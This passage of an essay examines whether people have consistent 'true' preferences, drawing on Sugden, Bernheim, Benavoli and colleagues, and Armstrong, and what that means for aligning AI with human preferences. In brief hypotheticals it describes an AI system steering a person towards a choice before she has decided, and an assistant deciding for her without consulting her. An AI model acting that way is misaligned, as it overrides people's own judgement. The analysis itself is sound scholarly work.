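4. So the approach assumes that each customer has some inner capacity for reasoning that would rank cake and fruit the same way wherever they stood. It treats her as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, which feeds the agent bad information and carries out its decisions badly.
5. Nobody has described how this inner agent reasons, and psychology gives no reason to expect one.

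To test the third step, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment, and his reasons may not settle the matter. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and they see no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by acting on it. If they are right, Joe's choices can depend on the display even though he has made no mistake.

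Even if a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner's ranking of cake and fruit would hardly be a preference that Joe already has. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person who would have to invent the ranking, perhaps arbitrarily.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave a real example of reasoning that leaves a choice open. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Savage later described the prizes as depending on a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

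| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage had first picked A and D, as many people do. But A and B give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, the two choices are identical, so expected utility theory requires either A and C or B and D. Savage switched from D to C and felt that he had corrected an error. But he would have been just as consistent if he had switched from A to B instead, and, as Infante and colleagues note, the theory does not determine which of the two consistent patterns is more rational.

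Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues question whether the reflective system could be the inner agent, because it evolved later and seems mostly to help the automatic system when that system runs into difficulty. We can't assume that it could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, considers whether models of attention can identify such an agent's preferences. A hungry worker thinks more about how filling a chocolate bar is and less about how healthy an apple is. To find his "true" preference, we would need to know how much attention each quality deserves. We can't just give every quality equal attention, because the answer would depend on whether we counted health and slimness as one quality or two. Defining the right amount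 of attention as whatever reveals his true preference would be circular. Sugden concludes that the idea of a true preference doesn't help explain what the worker does. In Sugden's view, the worker actually prefers what he wants in the situation he is in, so he may prefer the chocolate at five o'clock and the apple at two.

An observer can still infer preferences of this kind by making the utility function depend on the situation. The inferred function would help predict the worker's next choice, but a friend couldn't use it to decide which snack to order for him.

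The argument is most convincing for choices like Joe's, where the person has no considered view. It is weaker for Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, who thought hard about smoking and decided that he wanted to quit. An observer who gives more weight to Jack's conclusion than to his cravings is relying on reasoning that Jack actually did. Infante and colleagues also show only that nobody has identified an inner agent. People may still have settled preferences on many questions for some other reason.

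### Tidying up the data, and Bernheim's defence

Public bodies often need consistent figures even when people's answers conflict. Suppose a health service wants to rate life with a certain illness on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), and asks a patient two questions:

- What chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be just as good as living with the illness? She says 89%.
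- What state of health would be just as good as an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death? She describes living with the illness.

Under expected utility theory, her answers rate the illness at 0.89 and at 0.80. These numbers are invented, but surveys usually find a discrepancy in this direction. A common explanation is that the first question makes people think of life with the illness as what they already have, so that death counts as a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains. If u is the rating of the illness, p the chance she names and λ the extra weight on losses, then

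p(1 − u) = λ(1 − p)u

With p = 0.89 and λ = 2, u is 0.80, which agrees with her second answer.

In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a correction along these lines. They use people's choices to estimate the extra weight given to losses and the distortion of probabilities, then calculate ratings as if neither existed. In *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Sugden distinguishes two ways to understand their proposal. If it is debiasing, 0.80 is what the patient truly thinks and 0.89 is an error. If it is regularisation, she need not have made an error; the health service wants a consistent rating that stays close to her answers, and it takes responsibility for the rule that produces one.

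Sugden argues that regularisation is the more consistent reading of the proposal and a defensible one, because it presents a judgement by officials as a judgement. On this reading, the patient's actual preferences are the conflicting ones she expressed, and officials have constructed the figure of 0.80 from them. Officials could still choose a rule that suits their budget, but other people would at least know what to dispute. In his own approach to welfare, Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people instead of adopting regularisation.

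The economist Douglas Bernheim replied to Sugden's criticisms in 2021, arguing that behavioural welfare economics does not need to assume an inner rational agent, because it can accept that people often form their judgements only when they have to choose. In his version, an analyst calls a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options. The analyst respects all her other choices and, as in Bernheim's earlier work with Rangel, leaves options unranked where those choices conflict.

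If someone behaves like the median student in both mug experiments, the approach ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, because she would make those choices as either a seller or a chooser. It leaves the mug and $5 unranked, because she would keep the mug as a seller but take the money as a chooser. The range from $3.12 to $7.12 therefore differs from ordinary uncertainty, because more observations could confirm it without narrowing it.

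Bernheim's reply meets the objection to the inner agent, but it gives up a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues had already called the version that keeps every choice "rather unhelpful", because it can leave so much unranked. Excluding mistakes would leave fewer gaps, but it isn't obvious which choices are mistakes. A hungry worker choosing a snack for next week, for instance, might misunderstand the options or just care about different things at that moment.

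### What a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a broader objection that would apply even if everyone's choices were consistent. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, not why, so it gives little guidance about options she hasn't considered.

For example, two women might both prefer the opera to a concert and a concert to a night at home. One loves the singing, and the other goes because her friends do. If their friends move away, an observer who knows only their rankings can't tell which of them will keep going. The paper calls preference a "thin" concept, in contrast to "thick" ones such as beauty, humour and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. On this view, people construct preferences out of such values, in three stages:

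1. They evaluate the options separately by each value that matters, such as beauty and friendship.
2. They weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, which may leave some options unranked.
3. They decide what to do in the light of the resulting preferences.

A defender of utility functions could give each value its own term and weight, as many models of altruism and envy do. According to the paper, this is a good start, but probably not every value is a simple feature of an option. For example, to judge whether an action is helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. Using a sum of weighted terms also means assuming that people can always trade one value off against another.

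People may not be able to rank every pair of options. The paper gives the example of someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra $100 for moving should settle the matter, but she would probably find the choice just as hard. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is greater. The paper also cites experiments as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete in this way.

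Economists have a standard argument that such gaps are irrational. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Oslo against a job in Paris, whether or not the Paris job comes with a bonus. She might swap Paris with the bonus for Oslo, and then swap Oslo for Paris without the bonus, ending up worse off than she started. The paper replies that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. She would then refuse the second swap and stay with Oslo. This rule answers the charge of irrationality, but it makes her preferences harder to infer. An observer who sees only her refusal will conclude that she prefers Oslo to Paris without the bonus, when she is only following her rule.

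The paper treats values and reasons as basic and preferences as derived from them. Someone who has never weighed freedom against security may therefore have real values but no preference between the two countries. An AI system that assumed she had one might steer her towards a country before she had made up her mind.

### Several utility functions at once

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents gaps in a person's preferences by giving her several utility functions. If she has one for freedom and one for security, she prefers an option that does better on both, but can't compare two options when each does better on a different one.

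Most methods for training AI systems on human preferences force people to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who responds to a hard choice by weighting her utility functions, with weights that vary slightly each time. In an invented example, the weight on freedom averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the weight on security is 1 minus the weight on freedom.

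| Advantage of x over y in freedom | Advantage of x over y in security | Average weighted advantage | How often she picks x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | −8 | 1 | 71% |

In the second row, she picks x whenever the weight on freedom is above 8/18, or 0.44. An observer who assumes one utility function and the same amount of random error everywhere can't explain both rows. The observer will probably think she chooses carelessly, although she wavers only when her values conflict.

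Whether a person has settled preferences can affect whether an AI assistant lets her decide. An assistant that is certain what is best for her gains nothing by consulting her if it thinks she sometimes chooses wrongly. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that they can't compare two options. They prove that if a rational person can give that answer, leaving the decision to her is never clearly worse than deciding for her.

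In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues recovered the shape of two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. The observer knew that there were two functions, but would not know this about a real person. Real people might also say "I can't compare them" because they are tired or because the options are nearly the same. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish near-equality from a conflict of values mathematically, but a person might give the same answer in both cases.

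The "non-Archimedean" utilities in their title represent strict priorities, such as an instruction to shut down that no amount of success at a task can outweigh. Strict priorities can rank every pair of options, so they don't by themselves leave gaps in the ranking.

Benavoli and colleagues hold that a person's actual preferences can be incomplete, and that the observer should identify those gaps as well as the preferences. This keeps most of the original proposal but replaces the single utility function with a list of them. The question can still affect the result, since being asked to sell a mug could change how much weight someone gives to money.

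### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong prefers to fill the gaps. In a research agenda he published in 2019, he proposed to build a single utility function for a person in roughly four steps:

1. Find her partial preferences, which are comparisons in her own thinking that vary one thing and hold everything else fixed, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Short hypothetical questions can bring out more of them, provided they don't push her towards an answer.
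2. Group similar partial preferences and extend them to situations she hasn't thought about.
3. Put them on a common scale and add them up according to how strongly she holds them.
4. Adjust their weights to reflect her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about behaviour does not rule out this method, because the method uses information about how a person thinks. But Armstrong accepts that treating these mental comparisons as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

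What a person is found to prefer depends on both their preferences and the rules for combining them. Suppose Jack's desire for cigarettes has a weight of 5 and his concern for his health a weight of 4, but he also wishes he didn't want cigarettes. If this wish halves the weight of the desire to 2.5, his concern for his health outweighs it, but if the wish reduces the weight by only a tenth, to 4.5, the desire is still stronger. Jack may have no view about which rule is right, in which case whoever designs the procedure decides what he "prefers".

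Armstrong accepts that the utility function his procedure produces is constructed rather than discovered. "Actual preferences" would then refer to the partial preferences that go into the procedure, and the utility function would be an adequate summary of them. He wants a utility function partly because he expects it to stay more stable than other kinds of preference in an AI that can modify itself. He expects that people told "this is what you really prefer" will almost inevitably say no, and suggests involving them in constructing the function.

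One reader doubted the second step. He valued conscious experience but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was conscious, so he couldn't see how a machine would extend his preference to every possible case. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and placed the problem in another part of the agenda, which deals with connecting people's concepts to the world.

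*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* is sympathetic to the project but criticises how much of it relies on parts designed by hand. Early image recognition researchers also chose which features their programs should look for, but much larger models that learned their own features did better. The paper also argues that people are unreliable judges of how to combine their preferences, and that a machine acting on what they say about this would often cause disaster, so adding more layers of preferences about preferences would make the result worse.

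A commenter on that post suggested a simpler procedure. The system would find every reasonable way to extend a person's judgements to new cases, construct cases where these extensions differ, and ask her about those cases until few possibilities remained. The critic replied that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases, and sometimes say foolish things about the distant future to protect their current self-image.
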